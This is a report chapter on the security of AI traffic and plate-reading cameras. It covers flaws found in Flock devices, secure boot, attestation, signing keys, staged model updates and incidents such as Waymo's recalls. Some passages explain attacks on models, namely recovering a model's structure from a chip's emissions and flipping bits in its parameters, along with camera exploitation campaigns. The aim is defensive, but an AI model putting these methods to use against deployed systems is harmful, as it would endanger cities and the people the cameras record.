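The security researcher Jon Gaines bought Flock gunshot detectors, plate readers and the small computers that run AI for them on second-hand marketplaces, where anyone can buy such equipment. In November 2025, Gaines published the forty-five vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. Gaines reports that twenty-two of them have entries in the public CVE catalogue, which assigns numbers to known flaws. The flaws include weak authentication, poor use of encryption, and debugging functions the manufacturer had left switched on.

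The YouTuber Benn Jordan demonstrated the research in a video. A person holding the plate reader could access its data in less than 30 seconds and install other software on it, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*. Jordan said this required no decryption. The camera had also saved pictures of Jordan when no number plate was in view.

The day after the paper came out, Flock replied that an attacker would need physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware" (Flock Safety, 2025). The next spring, its chief information security officer called the findings legitimate but of low severity, and said that Flock's own staff had already found all of them (Castaldo, 2026, *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*). Castaldo also said that the researcher had acquired the camera illicitly, which conflicts with the account of a second-hand purchase. Castaldo added that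 the device had never been deployed and would have installed its missing updates if the researcher had let it connect to Flock's cloud.

The argument about updates is a reasonable defence of the cameras on the street, but it is weaker against theft, because a thief can also keep a camera offline. The claim of low severity is only partly consistent with the public ratings. *CVE-2025-47824*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates one flaw in the plate readers at 2.0 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59407* rates another at 9.8, which is critical. This second flaw is in an app on the cameras that contained a private key together with the password protecting it. The score describes the flaw in isolation, and the real damage depends on what Flock's systems accept the key for.

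A weakness that requires someone to be at the device can also become a remote one through another company's mistake. The Flock cameras that Jordan found open to the internet in December 2025 had a diagnostic page with no password, because the company had designed it for technicians standing at the pole. Castaldo says that a mobile carrier exposed the page by moving a small number of cameras from a private network to the public one. Flock has since added a login.

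### The camera that hackers copied

In the second case, a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a Flock plate reader that was in use above a road, very probably in Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee, and copied nearly all of its storage. The group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked data. The non-profit passed them to WIRED. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) presents the joint findings of 404 Media and WIRED.

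The hackers found several unencrypted sections of the camera's storage. One held an encryption key that opened another section containing video clips and images. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) gives the fullest figures, reporting 27,321 silent clips of one or two seconds each. Separate logs covering about 21 days recorded about 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. The hackers could not read much of the most sensitive storage because it stayed encrypted.

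The files also showed which tasks the camera did itself. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports about 20 Flock apps on a processor like those in mid-range phones. The software detected vehicles, bicycles, people and number plates, then cropped the useful images and uploaded them. Flock's servers appeared to read the plates and identify each vehicle's make and colour, which matches Flock's product sheet. The detection on the camera is still edge AI.

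Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that WIRED ran the recovered detection models on its own test footage, and the models detected a person in an ordinary selfie. They also detected people in 11 of the stolen clips, all riding motorcycles. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* reports that the operating system included face detection as a standard feature, which the camera did not use. The plate detector sometimes misidentified bumper stickers as plates, and once did the same with an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

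The clips contradict Flock Safety's earlier assurance, in *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), that someone who got hold of a device could not reach footage because the device kept it for only a very short time. The camera logged about 2,400 vehicles a day, so if it saved one clip per vehicle, the 27,321 clips would cover about 11 days of traffic. A limit on how long the server keeps data has no effect on clips stored on the camera.

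This camera may not be typical, though. TechSpot reports that its logs contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save images to full storage, as well as many crashes and reboots. A faulty clean-up routine might explain some of the leftover clips. Flock would still need to find out how many other cameras had the same fault.

Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, examined the published files and found that the camera ran Android 8.1, a version from 2017. Its recorded security patch date was June 2018, although Flock built this copy of the system in June 2025. Lee names two publicly known flaws that the camera probably still had, but had no camera to test. Castaldo had written months earlier that Flock adapts the necessary patches to its own version of Android. Flock could have done this for individual flaws without changing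 the recorded patch date, so the date alone doesn't prove that a particular flaw was unpatched.

Flock said that removing the camera was illegal, that it had received no report through its disclosure process, and that it had too little detail to assess the claims. None of the reports found evidence of a breach of Flock's cloud, which holds far more data than any camera, including the records that agencies share with each other. *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a former Secret Service cybercrime expert who agreed. However, Lee found credentials on the camera that might still have worked on Flock's servers. Lee did not try them because that would have been illegal, and only Flock can say with confidence whether anyone else did.

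### Copying a model from a chip's emissions

WIRED could run Flock's detection models because they were readable files in the copied storage. A vendor can prevent this by encrypting the model and letting only the AI chip decrypt it. While running the model, however, the chip still gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on what it is calculating.

In TPUXtract, published in 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University used those signals to attack Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small chip that runs models on devices. They held a probe near the chip while it processed inputs, so the method requires possession of the device and laboratory equipment. They recovered the model's structure, meaning the type, size and settings of each layer, but not its trained parameters.

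Working on one layer at a time makes the search manageable. Suppose a model has 30 layers, each with 1,000 possible settings. Guessing the whole model at once would mean searching 1,000³⁰ combinations. If the signal shows when each layer is right, the thief can work through the layers in order and needs at most 30,000 comparisons.

A thief can't run the vendor's product with the model's structure alone, but the structure saves a competitor some design work and gives an attacker a closer stand-in for designing adversarial patterns. For a roadside camera, an unprotected model file is probably a greater worry, because a thief who copies it gets both the structure and the parameters without measuring anything. A city that asks its vendor about model theft should start with how the device stores that file.

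### Corrupting a model in memory

A device's working memory holds each bit of a parameter as a small electric charge. In some memory chips, reading certain rows many times in quick succession disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer.

In GPUHammer (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in a model's parameters on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor for workstations and servers. They did it by running their own program on the same processor as the victim's model, though the program had no permission to change the parameters. A single well-placed flip could ruin an image classifier. The attack worked with the memory's error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a single flipped bit, but it reduces speed and available memory.

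One bit can do so much because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. The exponent works like the one in scientific notation, but with powers of two instead of ten. Flipping its highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A parameter of 0.3 becomes about 19,660, which swamps everything the model adds to it.

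Quantisation limits this damage. In the 8-bit format described earlier, with values between −1 and 1, the device stores 0.3 as the integer 166. Flipping the highest bit gives 38, which the device reads as −0.70. The error in that parameter is large, but its value is still within the normal range, so an attacker would probably need several well-chosen flips to do much harm.

GPUHammer also requires an attacker who can run programs on the victim's processor. Anyone with full control of a roadside camera can replace the model directly, so Rowhammer would add little there. Rowhammer matters more on a shared computer, such as a server that runs models for several city departments or several customers of one vendor. Sen and Dasgupta add that someone close to a device can make it malfunction by manipulating its environment. Heat or an unstable power supply, for example, can cause faults, but these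 are harder to aim at a chosen parameter.

### Secure boot

Secure boot, the start-up check that was off in the Slovak speed camera, works as a chain:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a public key, or its hash, in the chip in a way that nobody can later change. The chip also contains a small starting program in read-only memory.
2. When the power comes on, that program loads the next piece of software, calculates its hash and uses the public key to check the vendor's signature.
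3. If the signature is valid, the second program runs and checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system can then check the apps and the model file.
4. If any check fails, the device stops or starts a recovery version.

Secure boot stops a camera from starting with altered software, but it checks only the software its designers included. If the checks end at the operating system, an intruder can still swap the model file. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so a thief can reinstall software with a known flaw unless the chip keeps a count of versions and refuses earlier ones.

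Secure boot also doesn't protect a device after it starts. Flock's 2025 security alert listed an active debugging interface among the flaws in its devices. Such an interface can let a person give commands to a camera even after its software has passed every startup check.

### Isolated execution

Isolated execution keeps sensitive work apart from the rest of a device's software. The processor reserves an area of memory that the main operating system cannot read. When a camera needs to sign a message, the main system passes the message into the protected area, where a small program signs it with a secret key and returns only the signature. An intruder who takes over the main system can request signatures while the break-in lasts but can't copy the key.

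A design of this type could have changed the result in the Flock case, where hackers found the clips' decryption key in storage that anyone could read. If the key had been in a protected area or a separate chip, a copy of the storage would have contained only unreadable clips. The camera could still decrypt them while it was running, so the designers would also have to make the chip release the key only after a successful secure boot.

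A model can run in the protected area too, if there is enough memory. But many edge devices run their models on a separate AI chip. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* warns that if the path to that chip is unprotected, a privileged program on the device may be able to read or change the decrypted parameters. Sen and Dasgupta add that isolation slows processing, is missing from many of the smallest chips, and in some designs leaks information through timing or power use.

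Isolation also doesn't guarantee that the input is genuine. Images usually reach the protected area through the main system, where an intruder can replace them with yesterday's video. The model then correctly analyzes the old footage instead of the current scene.

### Attestation

Secure boot works inside the device, and a server elsewhere has no way of seeing whether it happened. Attestation gives the server evidence:

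1. As each program loads, the device calculates its hash, h, and sends it to a protected chip. The chip combines it with the value R that it already holds: R(new) = hash(R(old), h). The chip offers no way to set R directly, so its final value depends on every program that loaded and on their order.
2. The server sends the device a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs R and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
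4. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares R with the value for the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server gives the device the keys or credentials that it needs for the day's work.

The random number stops an intruder from recording a valid answer and sending it again later. The separate chip also makes the answer harder to fake than in the plain hash check described earlier.

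R describes what the device loaded, so it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in a running program. Microsoft therefore recommends that credentials expire and that the device prove its state again to renew them. R also can't show that the approved model is sound, so Microsoft recommends separate evidence of how the supplier produced it.

### Cameras that someone has moved or covered

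None of these three protections detects a change outside the electronics. As Microsoft puts it, "Physical controls address what measurement cannot see." Suppose that a camera in the 500-camera city watches a stop line from the side, 30 metres away, and someone turns it by three degrees. The picture shifts by about 1.6 metres at the stop line, so drivers who stopped correctly may appear to have crossed on red, or offenders may appear to have stopped. The software is unchanged, so the camera still starts normally and passes attestation. It would also pass if the thief had taken it home.

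Some of those controls are cheap. A switch in the housing can detect when someone opens it, and the operator can compare each day's view with a reference image to see whether the kerbs and poles are in the same place. An accelerometer, the sensor a phone uses to detect which way up it is, shows whether a camera has tilted. It won't reliably show a slow turn to the left or right, because gravity pulls on the camera in the same direction before and after.

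A covered lens is easier to notice because the picture goes dark or blurred. Someone could instead put a photograph of the junction in front of the lens, and it might pass the comparison with the reference image. The traffic count would then fall to zero, which should raise an alert at a junction with 10,000 vehicles a day, but at a quiet junction at night the operator might not notice until morning.

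### One key per camera or one for the fleet

If all 500 cameras identify themselves to the server with the same key, someone who steals one can pose as any of the others. How much this matters depends on how likely a theft is.

Suppose each camera has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and a thief can always extract its key. The chance that at least one of the 500 is stolen that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A city that uses one key for the whole fleet should therefore expect a thief to obtain it within the year.

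| | One key per camera | One key for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras a thief can pose as after one theft | 1 | 500 |
| Chance a year that a thief can pose as a given camera | 1% | 99.3% |
| Cameras that need a new key after one theft | 1 | 500 |
| Crew time at eight poles a day | One visit | 63 working days |

A thief posing as all the cameras could send the server false red-light flags from every junction, or report normal traffic from a junction whose camera is missing. Sending a new key over the network would not safely replace the 63 days of visits, because the server identifies the cameras by the old key, which the thief could use to request the new one.

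Giving each camera its own key takes little storage. The server can keep one master key, M, and calculate each camera's key from its serial number as K = hash(M, serial number). The manufacturer puts only K in the camera, and nobody can work back from K to M. The server is a tempting target, though, because anyone who steals M can calculate every camera's key. With public-key signatures, each camera holds its own private key and the server keeps only the matching public keys, so a thief who copies the server's list can't pose as any camera.

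The weak point is often how a camera first gets its own key. In the stolen Flock camera, Lee found one access key built into a software library that 19 of the 20 apps shared. The camera used this key to request its individual credentials from Flock's server, identifying itself only by its network hardware address. Lee presumes that anyone with the access key could request credentials for any Flock camera by giving its address, but did not test this. If that is correct, giving each camera its own credentials protects it no better than a single shared key would. The private key in the critical INCIBE entry has a similar weakness, because it is the same on every device with that version of the app.

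A buyer can check for this by extracting the software from two sample units and looking for identical secrets. If the vendor says every camera has its own key, the buyer should also ask what a new camera uses to prove its identity on the first day. A good answer is a private key that the factory generated inside a protected chip, with a record of the matching public key.

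## How are models updated in the field, and how do updates go wrong?

A camera that can prove its identity can safely request new software from a server, and it will need many updates during ten years on a pole. The vendor has to send a new model when streets change and a security patch when somebody finds a flaw. These updates go to hundreds of unattended devices, so a faulty update can be harder to repair than the problem it was meant to fix.

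### One update from start to finish

Suppose the vendor of the invented city's 500 cameras wants to replace version 11 of its model with version 12, which is better at recognising cargo bikes. A careful release has eight steps:

1. The vendor builds the new model, converts it to 8 bits, and records the training data, the conversion tool and the hash of the finished file.
2. Testers run the finished file on the same type of camera and compare its answers with version 11's as well as with the correct ones.
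3. Authorised staff sign a short description of the update, which contains the file's hash, its version number and the type of camera it is for.
4. The server sends the update to a small group of cameras. At an assumed 20 megabytes each, the whole fleet would need 10 gigabytes, less than half of what it already sends in a day.
5. Each camera verifies the signatures and the hash, and checks that the update suits its type and is newer than what it has.
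6. The camera installs the new model in a spare part of its storage and restarts with it. The old model stays where it was.
7. The operator watches the updated cameras for unusual flag counts, errors and restarts before the server moves on to the next group.
8. If something looks wrong, the operator rolls the cameras back to version 11.

Because the old model stays in storage, a camera that loses power halfway through the installation still has a complete model to start with. It can also return to the old model on its own, such as when the new one fails a self-test on a few stored images. Keeping the old model is worth the extra storage, since repairing the whole fleet by hand would take a crew months. IIoT World's *Securing AI at the Edge* gives manufacturers similar advice, recommending a small first group, monitoring, a permanent log of versions and a quick way back to the last good model.

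Secure boot keeps a version count to stop thieves from reinstalling old software, but the count also stops owners from rolling back an update. A camera whose count has reached 12 will refuse version 11 from anyone. The vendor can re-sign the old model as version 13, or design the camera to raise its count only after the new version has run without trouble for, say, a week. During that week a thief could reinstall the old version, which is a small risk unless that version has a known security flaw.

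The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends an alert whenever a device's software version or hash changes. During a planned release, the operator can match each alert to a group of cameras being updated, and any device whose alert doesn't match is worth inspecting in person.

### Dividing the signing keys

If one vendor key signs every update, anyone who steals it can take over the fleet. A plain signature also never expires, so someone who controls the network could send a camera a genuine but outdated model with a known flaw (a rollback attack), or keep telling it that no newer model exists (a freeze attack).

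The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that aims to block both. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What its holders sign | Where they can keep the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Offline, with release staff |
| Snapshot | The list of versions that belong together | On a server |
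| Timestamp | A short-lived note naming the latest snapshot | On a server that renews the note, perhaps daily |

A camera first checks the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one accepted. This lets the camera detect both a long gap without new timestamps and an old release. It then checks the snapshot against the timestamp, the file list against the snapshot, and the model against the hash in the file list. The snapshot prevents an attacker from pairing a new model with an old settings file, a combination the vendor never released.

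TUF also lets a role require several signatures. If a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each key in a year, and two of three keys must sign, the chance that the thief can forge an update is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. This holds only if the thefts are independent, so keeping all three keys on one build server is little better than having one key.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the short-lived note "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a narrow kind of attack. Also, if the server fails to renew the note, the cameras stop accepting updates, and a camera whose clock has reset after a power cut can't determine whether a note has expired. The protection is probably still worth having for a city that relies on automatic security patches, since nobody would otherwise notice that the patches had stopped.

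Uptane adapts the same roles for cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. An online server chooses the software for each car, and a separate store holds file descriptions that suppliers have signed with offline keys. The car installs a file only if the server's choice matches a signed description in the store. An intruder on the online server can therefore choose among genuine files but can't add a false one. Each car also keeps a list of the software on all its computers. A city could split the work the same way, with the vendor holding the offline keys and the city deciding which camera gets which version and when.

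Very small sensors may lack the memory for several signed lists. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group called SUIT that works on updates for such devices. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a manifest, a small bundle of data that identifies the update file and specifies where to find it, which devices it is for and how to check it. The manifest also contains commands that the device follows in order, such as confirming that the software is meant for it and copying the file into place. An earlier draft, the IETF's *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (2024), compares this to running a script.

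SUIT prevents rollback by giving each manifest a sequence number. A device rejects any manifest with a lower number than its current one. SUIT can also give signers different rights, so that a model supplier can replace the model but not the operating system. The manifest format was still a draft in June 2026, so a city can't yet require the finished standard in a contract.

### A more accurate model that makes new mistakes

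A genuine update passes all of these checks even if it does harm. Suppose testers run the old and new models on the same 10,000 images, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new model corrects 500 of the old model's mistakes and makes 300 new ones. A buyer who saw only the two accuracy figures couldn't tell whether it made 0 new mistakes or 800.

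New errors can matter more than the ones they replace, because people adapt to a system's known faults. Staff may have learned to double-check flags from the junction with the tram stop, but they won't know that the new model goes wrong somewhere else. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* with people who decided when to trust a model's advice, and found that a more accurate update could make the person and the model do worse together.

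The measured share of answers that change varies greatly with the size of the alteration. Packaging changed hardly any of the *CropCop* model's answers, while moving Shin's 8-bit file to a different kind of processor changed about 4%. Retraining alters nearly every parameter, so a city should probably expect at least as many changed answers from a retrained model.

Developers can train an updated model to make fewer new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classifiers by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, with more weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. But tying the new model too closely to the old one can limit its accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several models also reduces new errors, but it multiplies the computing power needed, and a roadside chip may not have enough.

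A city can look for new errors without retraining. The first group of cameras can run both the old and new models on the same vehicles for a week, while the city acts only on the old model's answers. In the example above, the models disagree on at least 800 of the 10,000 images. A person who checks 400 of those 800 will find about 150 new errors, compared with about 12 in 400 images chosen at random from the whole set. The cameras need enough spare capacity to run both models.

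### Waymo's school-bus error

In September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo explained the cause to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting robotaxi was in the school bus's way and should move.

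Waymo had not introduced a new rule about buses, so tests of only the prediction method might well have found nothing wrong. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction outside the normal schedule. The correction reached all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions.

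According to NHTSA (2025), the fleet drove about two million miles a week. The citations date from about seven weeks, so there was roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had tried the release on 30 vehicles for longer, those vehicles would have driven about 20,000 miles a week and taken more than a year, on average, to receive one citation. Events without a citation were probably more common, but replaying stored school-bus encounters through the new software would still have been a much quicker test than waiting for 30 vehicles to meet enough buses.

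Incidents around school buses continued after the update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more in November, although Waymo believed that the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the day. The NTSB (2026), which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

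Much the same happened with closed roads. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to the company's report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated all 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused an injury or collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways.

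Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, but was still working on the remedy on 20 November (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). The company attributes the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, so they may have a different cause from those in the spring. Either way, the June fix was not general enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes.

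### How many cameras to try first

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on Windows computers around the world. The file described suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. It used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand.

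CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent these data files to everyone at once so that customers could keep up with new attacks. A city could easily make the same mistake, since a model, a map of bus lanes and a table of thresholds are all data files. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to treat models, policies and configuration files as critical software, and to sign them so that the device can check each signature before loading the file.

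A first group of five cameras would have revealed a fault like CrowdStrike's within minutes. Rarer faults need a larger group. If a fault affects a share p of cameras, the chance of including at least one affected camera in a random group of n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For P to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of cameras affected | Cameras needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
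| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a fault that affects 1% of cameras, the first group would have to include 299 of the city's 500, which is too many for a useful trial. The formula assumes that each camera independently has a 1% chance of the fault. If exactly five of the 500 have it, a random group of 225 is enough, but that is still 45% of the fleet. A more practical first group of 50 would miss the fault more often than not.

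Operators can do much better by choosing the test cameras deliberately instead of at random. The affected 1% will often have something in common, such as a newer chip, a nearby tram line or a view into the evening sun. If the city tests at least one camera of every hardware version and at every unusual type of site, 20 cameras may reveal a fault that 200 random ones would miss. This works only for differences that somebody has recorded, so an accurate inventory of the fleet also makes its updates safer.

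The operator can also miss a fault even when the first group includes an affected camera. A crash is obvious, but if a model stops detecting cargo bikes, its data looks normal until somebody compares it with the footage. Before the release, the operator should therefore decide what to measure in the first group and what result would halt the update.

### Updates from a thief or a compromised supplier

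An attacker who has the vendor's keys, or access to the computers where the vendor builds its software, can send an update that passes every check on the camera. The best-known case involves ordinary network-management software from SolarWinds, a company with many government customers. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had inserted code into the product. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a customer who tested the update on one machine for a week would have seen nothing unusual.

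Dividing the keys helps against theft. If an update needs signatures from two keys and a thief has only one, the cameras reject the forgery, and the holders of the root keys can sign a new list that leaves out the stolen key. A vendor whose only key is fixed in every camera's chip can't revoke it this way and may have to replace the cameras.

Requiring several staff to sign an update helps less against a compromised build, because honest staff will all sign the same bad file. One defence is to build the software twice on separately managed computers and compare the hashes. Vendors can rarely do this for a model's entire training, because training usually involves random choices and hardware that rounds differently. They can do it for quantisation, which should give an identical file if the tool, settings and calibration images are the same. A second laboratory that repeated the conversion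 with a clean copy of the tool could detect a backdoor that a compromised tool had added.

The supplier can also be the attacker. Matt Brown, a researcher who takes such devices apart, says in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* that intelligence services are known to become the provider or to intercept equipment on its way to the buyer. Signature checks don't protect a city from a vendor that deliberately signs harmful software. A city that runs its own update server can at least test each update before sending it out, although an attacker can write malicious code that stays dormant until testing ends, as in the SolarWinds case.

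### Cameras that nobody updates

Neglected updates are much better documented than sabotaged ones. On 18 September 2021, Hikvision announced a flaw that lets anyone who can reach certain cameras over the network run commands on them without logging in. Rapid7, a security company, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and counted about 3 million Hikvision devices exposed to the internet, only some of which had the flaw.

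Attackers were still trying to exploit the flaw five years later. GreyNoise's *Spike in Attacks Targeting Digital Video Recorders in Ukraine* (2026) describes a surge of attempts against Ukraine from 23 September to 1 October 2026. Almost all came from four internet addresses, whose requests only tested whether a command would run. GreyNoise, which watches for attacks on its own decoy systems, can't say whether the surge was related to the Russian missile strikes of the same weeks, and nobody has shown that a real camera was compromised. Attackers also use the flaw elsewhere. The security company SonicWall detected more than 67 million attempted attacks on Hikvision cameras across UK networks in 2025, according to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* (2026).

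SC Media's *Operation CameraSwarm compromises over 14,500 Dahua devices* (2026) reports that attackers compromised 14,530 devices from Dahua, a Chinese camera maker that competes with Hikvision, between 17 June and 22 July 2026. Most were in Ukraine and Russia. The attackers guessed the passwords of 12,324 devices, used two flaws disclosed in 2021 to break into 1,923, and reached 283 through Dahua's cloud service, according to GajShield's *Hackers compromise 14,500 Dahua web cameras in 35-day campaign*.

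About 85% of these break-ins therefore needed no software flaw, and a fully patched camera with a weak password would have been just as exposed. On the cameras they entered through the 2021 flaws, the attackers created an account that can survive a password change and, on many versions of the software, a factory reset. Installing the missing patch afterwards would stop new break-ins through those flaws but might leave the intruder's account working.

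In autumn 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, warned that hackers were exploiting Dahua cameras, according to Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras*. The cloud service identifies each camera by its serial number, which follows a predictable pattern, so attackers can find cameras behind a firewall by guessing serial numbers. CERT-UA did not say who was responsible. More than 20 agencies blamed Russian military intelligence for an earlier campaign against the cameras of logistics and technology companies, according to Security Management's *Joint Advisory Warns of Russian Campaign*.

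Replacing such equipment quickly is hardly possible. Four Ukrainian companies imported nearly two million Hikvision and Dahua devices between 2014 and 2022, according to RFE/RL (2024). The two brands made up 74% of the national camera system for streets and other public places, according to IPVM's *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine*.

### The reports about Tehran's traffic cameras

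On 28 February 2026, an air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Financial Times soon reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to track senior officials' bodyguards. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (2026).

The Associated Press investigation, which appears in SecurityWeek as *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, also had two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. The person briefed on the operation said that almost all of the city's traffic cameras had been compromised for years and that their data went to servers in Israel. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond. The two news organisations may have spoken to the same people, so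 their reports are not necessarily independent. An Iranian member of parliament had said publicly the previous September that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections.

Nobody has published a technical account of how the intruders got in. The Associated Press points out that sanctions leave Iran with old equipment and pirated software, which rarely gets updates. Brown suspects that the cameras were on a private network where many devices needed no password once an intruder was inside. An insider could also have opened the network, which an update would not have prevented. The case is therefore good evidence that a city's cameras can become a military target, but weak evidence that missing patches were the cause.

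AI algorithms helped to work out from the footage officials' addresses, their routes to work and who guarded them, according to the person briefed on the operation. Brown adds that some newer cameras send out digital descriptions of faces along with the video. Anyone who broke into such a camera would get these descriptions without having to analyse the video.

### Quick patches and careful tests

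Once a vendor publishes a security patch, attackers can compare the old and new software to find out what it repairs. Testing the patch carefully before installing it gives them more time to exploit the flaw. Rushing an update can also cause harm, as it did to CrowdStrike's customers.

Updating in stages need not cause a long delay. If a city with 500 cameras updates five on Monday, 50 on Wednesday and the rest the following Monday, the last group waits a week. The Hikvision flaw had been public for five years when the attacks of autumn 2026 began. Owners who still had it more likely had no list of their devices, no automatic updates or no remaining support from the vendor. Careful testing would not have delayed them that long. Paul Marrapese, who found serious flaws in millions of home cameras, told Scientific American that "patching can be a nightmare" because the devices are so scattered.

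When attackers are already using a flaw, the city can shorten the first stage to an hour, or block access to the vulnerable service while the tests continue. Waymo similarly restricted its cars after it found that they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. By 20 April 2026 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, while its engineers were still developing the remedy (NHTSA (2026)).

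Permanent fixes for a model's behaviour can take much longer than security patches. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind crossing vehicles, and drove on into a collision. The correction started to go out in mid-September and reached the last vehicle on 6 November, nearly six months after the crash.

This difference is a good reason to keep security patches and model changes in separately signed files. A city can then install the patch within days and keep the old model until the comparison with the new one is complete. Waymo's school-bus correction included other changes to how the cars behave near school buses. Bundling changes reduces the number of releases, but engineers have more changes to search through if a new problem appears.

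### Whether a new model needs a new approval

The Slovak approval of Hikvision's speed camera identifies the software by a version number and a checksum. On a strict reading, any patch needs a new approval. If each approval takes months of laboratory work, the vendor has a reason to patch rarely, and the police have a reason to refuse patches in case they invalidate fines. But if updates never require a new approval, the certificate soon describes software that no camera runs.

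It seems more sensible to base the amount of retesting on what the update changes. A patch that leaves the hashes of the model and the measuring software unchanged needs only a record. A retrained model for the same task should repeat the approval's image tests, with a list of new errors. A laboratory that has kept the images can do this in a day or so. The slower tests for heat, damp and vibration need no repeat, because the housing is the same.

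If an update adds a new function to a device, such as number plate reading to a vehicle counter, the original decision to install the device no longer covers what it does, however accurate the new model is. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that operators link their device inventory to their change management process, so that new AI capabilities trigger a review. This depends on the vendor announcing the new function, which a contract can require.

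The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This rewards providers for saying in advance what they will change and how they will test it, but it could also tempt them to describe their plans so broadly that almost any change fits.

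American vehicle regulation relies on recalls instead of approving software in advance. In a software recall, vehicles usually do not return to a workshop, and the repair may begin before the recall. By 26 December 2024, Waymo's whole fleet had a release that greatly reduced collisions with gates and chains, but the company decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo has said it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should work for software that changes over time (EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026)).

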